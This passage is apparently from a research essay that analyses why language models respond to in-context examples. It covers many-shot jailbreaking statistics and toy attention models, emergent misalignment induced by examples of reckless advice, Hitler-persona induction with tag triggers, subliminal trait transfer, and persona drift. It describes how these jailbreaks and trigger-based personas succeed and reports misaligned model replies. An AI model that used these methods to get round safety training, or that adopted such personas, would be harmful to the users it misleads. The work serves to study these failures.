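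The coherence test keeps the individual answers but mixes them so that no single character could have given them all. For example, a prompt might combine a vain person's answers about work with a modest person's answers about family. A soft matcher needs only one similar example, so the mixture should hardly affect it on questions about work. A model that infers one character from all the answers should become less certain.

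*HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can simulate particular people, offers some evidence on coherence. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting a participant's changes of belief dropped sharply, to 39%, when it was given a different participant's answers on the same subject, so it had evidently been using details specific to each person. But models didn't preserve a person's identity from one subject to another, and *HugAgent* concludes that they rely on matching associations in the context rather than on a consistent identity.

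Soft matching predicts that combination of results. But the failure to carry an identity across subjects is weaker evidence than it looks, because a real person's views on one subject may be a poor guide to their views on another. Famous or extreme characters make a better test, since a reader who recognises one can predict the character's opinions on many subjects.

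## How much of many-shot jailbreaking can copying explain?

Anil and colleagues measured many-shot jailbreaking at many prompt lengths, so a copying account has to explain how the results change with length, not just the final outcome. They ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0 and some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all of which newer models have long since replaced.

The prompts covered three kinds of task. In the first, the examples showed an assistant complying with requests that the model would normally refuse, such as how to spread disinformation. The second used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. In the third, users asked harmless questions and received insults. On most tasks, five examples had little effect and 256 worked consistently. Insults needed the fewest examples. More than half of Claude's answers were insulting after about 8 examples, and more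 than 90% were after 256. On the psychopathy questions, all the models gave the malign answer almost every time after more than 128 examples. The success rate for harmful requests was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

### Can counting reproduce the success rates?

Suppose all the examples open the same way, and a model that copies this opening then always complies. If the opening is a single token that the model would otherwise almost never use, the pseudo-count formula gives a success rate of n ÷ (n + A). The table compares this with the results for requests about deceiving people. Each counting column uses the value of A that matches the result at 205 examples.

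| Examples | Measured success rate | Copying one token (A = 77) | Copying three tokens in a row (A = 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 17.2% | 6.9% |
| 32 | 18.4% | 29.4% | 19.7% |
| 64 | 36.7% | 45.4% | 39.8% |
| 128 | 51.2% | 62.4% | 60.9% |
| 205 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

The formula for copying a single token fits badly because it predicts far too many successes in short prompts. If the model has to copy three tokens in a row, the formula becomes [n ÷ (n + A)]³, which stays near zero until n is larger. That curve is within about 3 percentage points of the measurements up to 64 examples, but it is 10 points too high at 128.

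This shows only that copying could produce such a curve. Both A and the length of the opening were free to vary, and the calculation assumes that the examples share an opening and that copying it is enough to make a model comply. The first assumption is plausible, since three of the four sample answers to harmful requests that Anil and colleagues print begin with "1." and continue as numbered lists. The second assumption is more doubtful.

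### The power law

Success rates reveal little about short prompts, where almost every attempt fails. The researchers therefore also measured the NLL of particular harmful answers, which can fall long before the model starts producing such answers. With n examples in the prompt, it followed the formula

NLL = C × n^(−α) + K

C sets the intercept, the exponent α sets the rate of decrease, and K is the lower limit, regardless of the number of examples.

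The law held for all three kinds of task. *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?* also found that examples made harmful answers more likely in Llama models, but the probability levelled off and the models remained safe. This plateau is consistent with copying, because the probability of copying also levels off for an induction head that gives weight to partial matches.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, including trivia and logic problems. They suggest that jailbreaking relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning. Copying is one such mechanism, but the answer to a trivia question usually isn't in the prompt, so the examples must be helping in some other way, perhaps by showing what form an answer should take. Similar curves also occur outside language. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports a test in which error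 fell by 5.9% with each doubling of the number of examples, an exponent of about 0.09.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family often had larger exponents, meaning that they learned faster from the examples. A simple counter doesn't predict this. Its exponent approaches 1 in long prompts whatever the value of A, so giving more weight to the counts would lower the line without making it steeper. But the evidence on size is mixed, because in an older family of models, a formula with the same exponent for every size fitted the results well on tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, though it failed on the psychopathy questions.

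### A head that averages its examples

To explain the power law, Anil and colleagues analysed a toy model in which a single attention head gives equal weight to every example. Earlier layers summarise each example as a vector, and later layers use the head's output to answer the final question.

The argument is easier to follow if each vector is a single number. Let v_i be the summary of example i, and suppose these summaries have mean v and variance s² across all the examples that could appear. With n examples chosen at random, the head outputs their average:

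h_n = (v_1 + … + v_n) ÷ n

This average has mean v and variance s² ÷ n. Let f(h) be the probability that the attack succeeds when the head outputs h. Close to v,

f(h_n) ≈ f(v) + f′(v) × (h_n − v) + ½ f″(v) × (h_n − v)²

Averaged over many random prompts, the middle term vanishes, because h_n is above v as much as below it. The average of (h_n − v)² is the variance, s² ÷ n. This leaves

average success ≈ f(v) + f″(v) × s² ÷ (2n)

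The gap between the success rate and its limit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. If the success rate's limit is above zero, the NLL approaches its limit at the same rate. The version with full vectors works the same way.

The derivation predicts how fast success approaches its limit with more examples, but not whether success rises or falls toward that limit. It rises only if f″(v) is negative, as it would be near a ceiling. If f″(v) is positive, extra examples make the attack less successful.

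The head's average output is also v from the first example onwards, and further examples only make the output less variable. Jailbreaking seems to involve a more gradual shift. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes this shift as a drift like that produced by fine-tuning (further training).

A second part of the toy model does produce a gradual shift, because the head also gives some attention to the start token. If that token's attention score is lower than an example's by δ, its weight relative to one example is e^(−δ). Writing A for this weight, and ignoring random variation between examples, the output becomes

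h_n = [n × v + A × v_start] ÷ (n + A)

This has the same form as the pseudo-count formula, with v in place of the observed frequency and v_start in place of the prior guess. As in the induction circuit, the start token acts like A imaginary examples. For A to equal 23, as in the last column of the table, the start token's score would have to be about 3.1 higher than an example's, because e^3.1 is roughly 23.

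The head's resemblance to a counter doesn't show that it copies, because it averages vectors that could contain anything, while a counter averages probabilities. The researchers based the toy model on work on function vectors and treat continuing a repeated token as a special case. If each vector contained evidence about the speaker's character, the gap would still shrink as 1/n.

### Predicted and measured exponents

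The toy model and simple counting both predict an exponent of 1. Anil and colleagues don't report their fitted exponents, but their graphs limit how large the exponents could be. For prompts of 1 to 64 examples, the NLLs of answers to harmful requests lie roughly between 400 and 560 nats. If K is zero, even a fall from 560 to 400 nats would give an exponent of only about 0.08.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the power law on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, using the average NLL per token. The slopes they report for insults also imply an exponent below 0.1.

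One-word answers behave quite differently. The graph for the personality questions covers NLLs from about 10 nats to 0.001 nats. If the NLL fell by a factor of 100 between 2 and 128 examples, which is only half of that range on a log scale, the exponent would be 1.1.

A low exponent for long answers doesn't rule out counting, because the NLL of a whole answer combines parts that the examples affect very differently. Suppose an answer has a three-token opening whose tokens each follow the pseudo-count formula with p0 = 0.01 and A = 10, and the rest of the answer has an NLL of 400 nats regardless of the number of examples. Between 1 and 100 examples, the opening's NLL falls from 6.9 to 0.3 nats, with an average exponent of 0.7. But the total only falls from 406.9 to 400.3 nats, and a power law fitted to those totals has an exponent of 0.004.

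Low exponents can also arise when there are many different things to learn. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes a learner that masters each situation only after encountering it. If the probability of the k-th most common situation is proportional to k^−(1+β), the unmastered share falls as a power law with exponent β ÷ (1 + β), which is 0.09 when β = 0.1. A copier that needs a separate example for each kind of phrase could therefore learn very slowly.

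Copied openings probably can't account for the whole fall in NLL, though. Judging by the graphs, the NLL of a long answer drops by tens of nats, whereas three tokens that each start at 1% probability can contribute at most 13.8. The rest must come from format, style and content. Some of that could still be copying. The 1991 speech-recognition cache gained 0.26 nats per word from repetition, which would be 26 nats over 100 words, but a cache would improve a modern language model less.

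The NLL of one particular answer also doesn't measure how likely a model is to misbehave. As the number of examples in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment increased from 4 to 48, the share of insulting replies rose from 42% to about 96%, but the NLL per token fell by less than a fifth. The NLL of a particular insult can stay high even when the model almost always insults the user, because there are many ways to word an insult.

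### Scoring answers one token at a time

A better test would keep the tokens separate. The program that Anil and colleagues used already calculates an NLL for every token before adding them up. Researchers could compare each of these figures with the prediction of a cache model serving as the copying baseline. An invented result for one harmful answer shows what they might learn:

| Part of the answer | NLL without examples | Cache model with examples | Language model with examples | Copying's share of the gain |
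|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 14 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Format, such as list numbers | 60 | 30 | 25 | 86% |
| Content | 400 | 390 | 370 | 33% |
| Whole answer | 474 | 421 | 396 | 68% |

The overall share of 68% combines the cache's perfect match with the language model on the opening and its poor match on the content. Researchers could look at which content words improved. Soft matching might explain the improvement if those words also occurred in similar examples, but new words that suited a malicious speaker would be harder to explain this way.

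The opening of the answer needs a separate check. Each token's NLL is conditioned on the answer's earlier tokens, and once an answer has started to comply, even a model given no examples is likely to continue. Much of the difference between complying and refusing therefore appears in the first few tokens, whether the model is copying or inferring something.

One solution is to score an opening that none of the examples use. Suppose that without examples a model begins 90% of its answers with "Sorry" and 0.5% with "Certainly". The prompt then supplies 100 examples that all begin with "1.". If A is 10, counting multiplies the probabilities of both unused openings by 10 ÷ 110, reducing them to 8.2% and 0.045%. "Sorry" is still 180 times as likely as "Certainly". If the real model made the two about equally likely, exact-match counting couldn't be the reason.

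### Examples on other topics

Changing the examples' content is more informative than fitting curves to their number. When Anil and colleagues showed Claude 2.0 only discriminatory answers and then asked for help with deception, the attack failed. A mix of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. For most other kinds of request, leaving out the matching category weakened the attack, but success still rose steadily with the number of examples.

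Bare copying doesn't easily explain the failure, because a discriminatory answer should provide a compliant opening to copy as well as any other answer. But the openings may have differed, since the one discriminatory answer the paper prints is a short essay and its deception answer is a numbered list. Repeating the experiment with every example in the same format would show whether this difference mattered.

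Soft matching explains more of the pattern, since a varied prompt is more likely to contain something close to the final request. When the researchers also tested the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, examples from the same category as the final request helped, especially in shorter prompts. Soft matching predicts this, because a long, varied prompt usually contains some close matches anyway. However, the same-category prompts had to repeat some requests, which may have contributed.

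Inference gives the simplest explanation of why variety helps. Suppose the model is inferring whether the assistant answers only discriminatory questions or answers everything. Discriminatory examples fit both hypotheses equally well, so even a thousand leave the odds unchanged. A single compliant answer on another subject is strong evidence against the first hypothesis. But "answers everything" could be a narrow rule rather than a character, so this result supports task inference but doesn't establish persona inference.

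### Changed role labels

Anil and colleagues swapped the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". In the insults task, these changes shifted the intercept of the power law but barely changed its exponent. They also seemed to make the attack more effective, possibly because post-training had used only the standard labels.

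A counter would behave in much the same way. Consistent new labels leave the counts unchanged. When NLL is roughly A ÷ n, the height of the line on a log-log plot depends only on A. If post-training has less influence on unfamiliar formats, A is smaller and the line moves down without changing slope.

Ackerman and Panickssery, by contrast, found that unfamiliar labels flattened the curve. They suspect that their small model had trouble inferring what the labels meant. In their table, the flattening is significant for three sets of harmful requests but not for insults, which the original experiment used.

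Counting alone does not easily explain evidence from inside the model. Anil and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's internal vectors at the user and assistant labels across 1,000 conversations. In other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant. Over the first few exchanges, the vectors for "banana" and "orange" came to resemble those for the real labels. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, which led the model to initially represent the two roles in reverse.

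The model had evidently inferred which label belonged to which speaker, and a table of counts doesn't represent that. But identifying the assistant is different from inferring its character, and the experiment didn't test whether the attack depends on matching labels to speakers.

### Harmless examples and meaningless text

Later work found that the examples may not have to show compliance with harmful requests. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Harmless questions and answers were often as effective as harmful ones, and in Llama models meaningless filler text was too. Prompt length mattered more than the topic or variety of the examples, contrary to what Anil's team had found.

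Filler text contains no compliance to copy and no character to infer, so if it undoes refusals, a third explanation is that a long context weakens the influence of safety training regardless of its content. But the main prompts used to test this also included an instruction that encouraged the model to drop its refusals, and the filler may only have made that instruction more effective. The models were much more resistant when given a safe instruction. The test also used only 50 harmful requests.

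Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran a larger test, with 1,404 harmful requests and up to 128 examples in most prompts. They mixed examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and with harmless ones. In three of the four models, a larger proportion of harmful examples generally produced more harmful compliance, so the effect didn't depend only on the number of compliant answers. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, resisted almost every mixture.

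Adding harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed reduced compliance in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B. It had no clear effect in OLMo-3.1-32B and very slightly increased compliance in GPT-OSS-20B. The harmful examples always came right before the final request, so their distance from it doesn't explain the reductions. Dai and Patel suggest that harmless examples reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. An averaging head could produce the same reduction without inferring a persona, because each harmless example shifts the average away from the harmful ones.

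The effect of harmless examples also depended on training. An early version of OLMo, trained only to imitate good answers, complied with more harmful requests when the prompt included more harmless examples. The effect disappeared after developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. The prompts provided the same counts at both stages, so the difference must come from how the model used those counts.

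The order of the examples also affected compliance. With 32 of each kind, the three susceptible models complied most when the harmful ones came last. In Gemma, compliance was 35 percentage points higher than when they came first. Neither a simple count of examples nor inference of a single, unchanging character would depend on order. A cache that gives more weight to recent text would produce this effect, but so would inference about a speaker whose behaviour can change.

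### Copying the opening without complying

The three-token calculation relies on the doubtful assumption that copying an opening leads to compliance. Dai and Patel also tested this assumption. They began every example answer with either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!" and recorded how often models reused these words.

Llama often copied the opening and refused anyway. "Answer:" appeared in 86.9% of its refusals, and "Sure I can help with that!" in 51.5%. Copying even an explicit offer of help was therefore not enough to make Llama comply with harmful requests.

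Gemma opened with the offer of help in 52.1% of its compliant answers but in only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that a decision to refuse overrides the format shown in the examples. Alternatively, copying the opening might cause Gemma to comply, since the opening comes before the rest of the answer. But that can't explain the 47.9% of compliant answers without the copied opening.

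## Can examples on one subject change the model's character on another?

A narrow rule such as "comply with everything" could explain a successful jailbreak, but not why a model would give a malicious answer when asked for its one wish. If the examples never mentioned wishes, the model also had no wording to copy.

Researchers first saw this kind of transfer in fine-tuned models, such as the models that turned malicious after training on insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect without training. They gave models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) examples of narrow misbehaviour, followed by harmless questions on unrelated subjects. With 16 examples, 1% to 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples.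 The effect appeared with as few as two examples.

Larger models were typically more susceptible. That fits persona inference, but larger models also often learn faster from examples of any kind. Having a model write out its reasoning before answering did not reliably protect it. This counts slightly against verbatim copying, because the answer no longer comes directly after the examples.

Afonin and colleagues suggest that the examples create a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. Telling models to put safety first lowered the rate of misaligned answers, and telling them to put the context first raised it. This result is expected whether the models are copying or inferring, because an instruction to follow the context should strengthen both equally.

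### Reckless advice and how it is presented

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight harmful answers, either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and then tested it on 64 questions. When the answers appeared as example exchanges, about 31% of the model's replies were misaligned after the financial advice and 32% after the sports advice, compared with less than 1% for each when the same answers appeared as documents.

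Some of the 64 questions were about money or danger, so the researchers repeated the analysis without any that touched on finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or people in acute distress. The remaining 35 questions covered subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing, and the rates barely changed, at 29% and 31%. But the effect was uneven, as only about 60% of these questions got misaligned replies more often after example exchanges than after documents.

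Copying the examples' wording can't explain a misaligned reply about philosophy, but following a narrow rule might. In one case, a user described feeling isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family back home. The model could have inferred that the adviser in the examples was malicious, or it could have learned to recommend the most drastic option, as the financial examples did.

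Another set of examples makes that rule less likely. When the examples stated common false beliefs instead of reckless advice, 17% of Gemini's replies were still misaligned, compared with under 1% when the false beliefs appeared as documents. A broader rule, "give a bad answer", would fit both the reckless advice and the false beliefs. Plain factual questions, such as whether water is wet, could again show whether the model is following this rule or has adopted a character.

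The researchers then tried other ways of presenting one set of financial answers:

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Example exchanges | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Exchanges labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
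| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The third row is close to the contrary-evidence test. Labeling the answers as bad examples removed the effect, even though the label hardly changes the counts. Neither exact-match counting nor soft matching predicts this. But the label may also have worked as an instruction not to imitate the answers, so the result doesn't distinguish a learned rule from an inferred character.

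The results with the assistant's log are hard to explain by persona inference. If a model treats the assistant's past answers as evidence of the Assistant's character, a log of eight reckless answers should have had a large effect, but it had very little unless the model was also instructed to continue. Placing the harmful answers in the assistant's real earlier turns gave the same result. Without the instruction, no more than 5% of replies were misaligned in either Gemini or Grok 4.1.

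With the instruction, only Grok's rate depended on whether the harmful answers came from the assistant or from a software tool the assistant had consulted. Gemini's rate rose to about 50% in both cases. Grok's rose to 35% after financial advice and 19% after sports advice from the assistant, but stayed below 2% when the advice came from a tool. Grok's behaviour therefore looks more like persona inference, while Gemini's looks more like carrying out a request to imitate text.

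Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could produce much of this pattern. The same instruction had no harmful effect when the documents contained sound advice of similar length and style. This also makes it unlikely that the model was copying the brisk manner of an advice column, though it could still have copied the recklessness of the advice.

With two to eight examples of bad financial advice, about 40% of Gemini's replies were misaligned. With 64, only 8% were, and the model refused more often. Counting and simple persona inference both predict that more examples will have more effect. A long run of terrible advice may make the prompt look like an attempt at manipulation. But this test used only one collection of examples, so the later ones may have been less effective.

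Many models didn't show the effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies, although with 32 replies per condition, the test could have missed a true rate of up to about 10%. Kimi K2.5 showed a small effect after false beliefs and almost none after financial advice. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples. Afonin's team found misaligned answers in the Qwen family, so susceptibility may vary between versions of a model or between sets of examples.

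Errors by the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, are not a good explanation for the positive results. Human raters labelled 320 of the replies it had scored, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They found 31% misaligned after financial examples and 26% after sports examples, compared with about 1% or less after documents. In a second check on 80 replies, mostly from the later experiments, a human confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged and found 20 more that it had missed.

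### A biography without opinions

Because the examples in these experiments are harmful, the model might be copying some of the harm in its replies from the examples' meaning. Berczi and colleagues avoided this problem by using harmless facts about Hitler, such as "I was born in Austria near the German border".

With about six of these facts, half of Llama 3.3 70B's answers to questions about its name, parents and birth matched Hitler's identity, and with 15, nearly all did. Each fact fits many people, but together they narrow the possibilities quickly. If each fact fitted a tenth of the well-known figures in the training data, independently of the others, all six would fit only one figure in a million. The researchers found that the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues fitted this rise in matching answers well.

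They also asked five open-ended questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it thought of gender roles. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and the average fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the average fell only from about 91 to 74. If the five are among the 38, scores on the other 33 fell by about 14 points on average, compared with 39 for the five. The persona made little difference to the answers to many of the added questions, especially those about AI and society.

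The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions. One of the original five asks the model to choose historical figures for a dinner party, and an answer in character could score badly just for its guest list. The judge may also have marked down harmless answers because they came from "Hitler". But the drop on the broader set of questions is still large.

Another possibility is that any long first-person biography weakens the Assistant's character. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* provides a control for this. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model up to 32 facts about each of 44 personas, 24 harmful and 20 benign.

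| With 32 facts in the prompt | Replies that adopted the identity | Average alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful personas, such as Stalin and Voldemort | 93% | 11 |
| Benign personas, such as Marie Curie and Mozart | 97% | 90 |

The prompts for harmful and benign personas had the same format and number of facts, and the model adopted both kinds of persona almost equally often. Only the harmful personas made its answers much worse, and every one of them scored lower than every benign one. Prompt length and the loss of the Assistant's name can't explain that difference, so the model must have used what it knew about each person.

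This is the best evidence so far for persona inference, but the score depends on only two questions, one about ruling the world and one about choosing between absolute power and the lives of 100 strangers. Both are almost ideal for exposing a tyrant. Some of the facts could also include the persona's name, in which case the model didn't have to infer who was speaking.

A model that adopts an identity doesn't always adopt the character that goes with it. In the experiment by Berczi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Post-training may limit how fully some models act out a persona, even when they have correctly identified it.

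### Tags and contrary evidence

Berczi and colleagues also made the persona depend on a trigger. They mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers, such as "As an AI, I don't have a birthplace", and put formatting tags around the Hitler facts only. The model identified as Hitler almost every time when the final question had the same tags, and stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. Moving the tags to the assistant's answers reversed the pattern.

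Soft matching would produce part of this result, because a tagged question resembles the tagged examples more closely than an untagged one does. But it wouldn't supply Hitler's name or his parents' names if the facts left them out. The simplest explanation is that a surface match selects the relevant examples and the model infers a speaker from them. A model could also infer two speakers and use the tags to tell which one is talking.

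In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then tried to undo the effect by putting assistant-like answers in the prompt. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. The drop fits persona inference, since more training would strengthen the prior belief that the speaker is Hitler. It also fits counting, since more training could equally strengthen the prior that the examples are counted against.

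The recovery also does not show that the model reconsidered who was speaking. The added answers repeatedly used phrases such as "As an AI", and a model that copied this opening would probably continue like an assistant. Adding a sentence that gives an innocent explanation for the biography would avoid this problem.

Adding only four or eight assistant-like answers sometimes made the lightly trained models identify as Hitler more often than adding none. Berczi's team suspects that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and triggered the persona before the content of the answers could counteract it. If so, the format can temporarily outweigh the meaning, which is more like pattern matching than careful inference about a speaker.

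The effect of contrary answers also depended on tags. In a model fine-tuned to adopt the persona only when tags were present, tagged contrary answers reduced identification as Hitler from 60% to 0%, while untagged ones increased it to 72%. The model apparently treated the assistant's untagged answers as more evidence that tags separate the two characters.

### Characters that examples fail to produce

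Three other sets of examples produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues gave models up to 90 examples involving German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, all taken from earlier fine-tuning experiments. The bird names are the most informative case, because fine-tuning on archaic names can make a model adopt a nineteenth-century persona.

Berczi's team suggests that the prompt must point to a coherent persona that appears widely in the training data. This may be right, but it is an explanation after the fact. It is also less convincing for the bird names, because fine-tuning on them succeeded and ninety archaic names should be strong evidence of an old-fashioned speaker.

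Another possible explanation is that a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", accounts for every example, so the model doesn't need to infer anything about the speaker. No comparably simple rule covers Hitler's birthplace, habits and taste in music. If this explanation is right, mixing the bird names with dated remarks about medicine, travel and politics should make the nineteenth-century character appear.

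Variety can't be the whole explanation, because eight pieces of financial advice are also very similar to one another and still affected Gemini's answers about philosophy. Another difference is that reckless advice is out of character for the Assistant. The Assistant might well have given the answers about dishes and birds, so they provide little evidence that somebody else is speaking.

Whether a model adopts a persona also depends on how famous the persona is. Sturgeon and colleagues used the biographical method with 15 historical personas, including five generic types such as a Victorian spiritualist. With 32 facts, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity in 50% of its answers on average, but the rate ranged from 80–100% for the more famous characters to zero for obscure ones.

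When a system prompt described the persona directly, the model adopted the identity every time, so it was able to play the obscure personas. When given only facts about them, it failed either to infer who they were or to adopt the persona without being told. Even when the facts did lead the model to adopt the identity, they conveyed less of the character than a direct description. Worldview answers averaged 30 out of 100 for being in character with 32 facts, compared with 59 with a direct description.

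Famous characters may therefore be a poor guide to personas in general. A model that recognises Hitler can recall his opinions as it recalls other facts, but it has to infer an unknown speaker's values from a few answers. *HugAgent* found that models did not carry an ordinary person's identity from one subject to another. The misaligned replies after financial advice suggest that a famous name isn't necessary, but "someone who gives terrible advice" is also a stock character, which the model may recall in the same way.

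An experiment based on the Terminator films shows the role of stored knowledge especially clearly. In the films, the machine is a killer in 1984 and a protector in 1995. When Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a single example and set the scene in 1984, about 44% of its answers were evil. The rate later levelled off at 70–79%. With the scene set in 1995, it stayed between about 2% and 8%. One example is too few for counts to accumulate gradually, and changing the date would affect the answers only if the model had stored knowledge of the story.

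### Inferring a character without becoming it

It remains a serious possibility that the model is role-playing on request and that the examples don't change its own character. A reader who tried to reproduce the Hitler experiment put all the facts and the final question into one user message. Llama often commented on the text rather than answering as the person it described. In one reply, it described a person from Germany or Austria in the late nineteenth or early twentieth century who probably held traditional views on gender roles, and then gave a neutral answer of its own.

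In that reply, the model inferred a character without adopting it. Berczi and colleagues said they had seen similar behaviour, with models recognising that the user wanted them to pick up a persona and then trying to work out which one. Models can therefore infer a persona from the content of the examples without adopting it. Adoption seems to depend on whether the prompt presents the examples as a role to continue.

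Measuring a model's internal vectors could show whether a character is active before the answer begins. Liu and colleagues tried this in gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model. They compared its vectors for harmful and sound advice, with and without the instruction to continue, and isolated a direction associated with harmful advice combined with that instruction. Vectors for new questions also shifted in this direction. A direction found with financial advice also worked for sports advice.

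But changing the signal did not control behaviour. Without any intervention, the model gave misaligned replies 20% of the time. Pushing its vectors against the direction reduced this to between 12.5% and 19%, but pushing them in random directions had effects of similar size. Pushing them along the direction should have raised the rate, but it fell to 9%. The signal may accompany the misaligned character without causing it.

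The measurements by Sturgeon and colleagues include a useful control. They gave the model a false statement in the user's turn and recorded, before any answer, how true its internal vectors made the statement appear. Some statements were errors that the persona would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light. Others were false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. The table shows how much better the believed errors held up when the prompt contained 32 facts of various kinds, relative to a prompt without facts:

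| Facts in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| About the persona | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| About the other 14 personas, mixed | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral, quoted from Wikipedia | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral, written by a GPT model | 0.33 | −2.24 |

The second row is a form of the coherence test. The effect disappeared in Qwen, as persona inference predicts, but about three-quarters of it remained in Llama. Llama may have inferred something vaguer than a particular person, such as a speaker from the past, which the mixed biographies would still suggest. The neutral facts also had some effect in Llama, so part of the shift does not depend on the biographical content.

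### Transfer through unrelated associations

A change in answers on an unrelated subject can also come from an accidental link between words. Research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggests this possibility. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how researchers tell one model that it is obsessed with cats and have it write number sequences. A second model, fine-tuned on these sequences, sometimes comes to prefer cats too, although the sequences never mention them.

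Putting the same number sequences in a prompt helps test whether they can change a model's preferences without training. If a model reading them began to prefer cats, the numbers would contain a clue that it could use in context. If only training on them had this effect, the trait would depend on changes to the weights, and the experiment would provide little evidence about in-context personas.

A simpler test shows that some numbers in a prompt can influence a model's stated preference. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers used the system prompt to tell a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters that it loved a certain number, then asked for its favourite animal. Some numbers made a particular animal a more likely answer, for example 087 for owls and 747 for eagles. The researchers found no such link for cats, dogs, dolphins or elephants.

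The model linked the number 087 with owls during training, so mentioning one makes the other more likely. The transfer test would count this as an effect without shared wording, even though loving 087 is not evidence of an owl-loving character in any ordinary sense and the model had inferred nothing about a speaker. Such links are a less plausible explanation for the contrast between 24 harmful and 20 benign personas, because they would have to favour malicious answers for every tyrant and villain and decent ones for almost everyone else.

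## Why do personas drift in long conversations?

In the earlier experiments, researchers used biographies and forged dialogues to change a model's behaviour deliberately. An ordinary conversation can also change it, without anyone intending to. Suppose a travel company tells a chatbot to play a cheerful tour guide, and a recently bereaved customer spends an hour asking it about cancelling a holiday. By the end, the chatbot may have stopped playing the cheerful guide.

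One explanation is dilution, in which the company's instruction becomes a smaller part of the text and loses influence whatever the customer says, so the model returns to its usual Assistant manner. Copying would instead move the replies towards the wording and register (the level of formality and emotion) that fill the transcript, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. If the model is inferring a character, the direction of drift depends on what the conversation implies about the speaker. For example, a person who listens to somebody's grief for an hour is probably a close friend, so the model would start to answer as a close friend, even when the customer asks about changing jobs.

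Dilution and copying can work together, because any attention the instruction loses goes to other text, which the model can copy. Suppose an attention head averages its inputs and gives the instruction as much weight as A messages. After n messages, the instruction's share of the attention is A ÷ (n + A). If A is 20, the share is a half after 20 messages and a sixth after 100. This falling share limits how much of the assigned persona can remain, but the other messages determine the direction of the drift.

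Copying its own replies doesn't by itself push a model in any particular direction. Suppose the pseudo-count formula, with A = 10, gives a 10% chance that the first reply is sombre. If it is, the chance for the second rises to 2/11, or 18%. If it isn't, the chance falls to 1/11, or 9%. Weighted by how likely each case is, the average is still exactly 10%. A model that counts only its own replies can make an early chance result persist, but a consistent drift must have another source, such as the user's messages.

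### Drift within eight rounds

Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be joyful. To measure drift without disturbing the conversation, they went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a test question and scored the new answer with a short program. One such program estimates how likely a text is to be French.

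In 200 conversations between copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the chatbots followed their own instructions less as the conversation went on. They also gradually began following their partner's instruction, which wasn't in their prompt. Copying predicts this second change and dilution doesn't, because the partner's messages made up about half of the transcript. But a model could also infer from a joyful exchange that both speakers are joyful people. The chatbots also drifted when their partner had no instruction, though they could still have copied its ordinary messages.

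The researchers suspected that personas drift because of attention decay. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of the attention at 500 tokens and 5% at 1,000, with the share falling slightly at each new token. They found instead that the instruction's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. In their mathematical account, a model's own words produce internal vectors much like those already present, while a user's words can add new directions. The simplest version of dilution, in which only the amount of text matters, therefore doesn't fully explain the pattern.

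Li's team warns that this shows only that attention decay and drift occur together. The published graph also covers only one attention head, in a 7-billion-parameter model much smaller than the one used in the main drift experiment.

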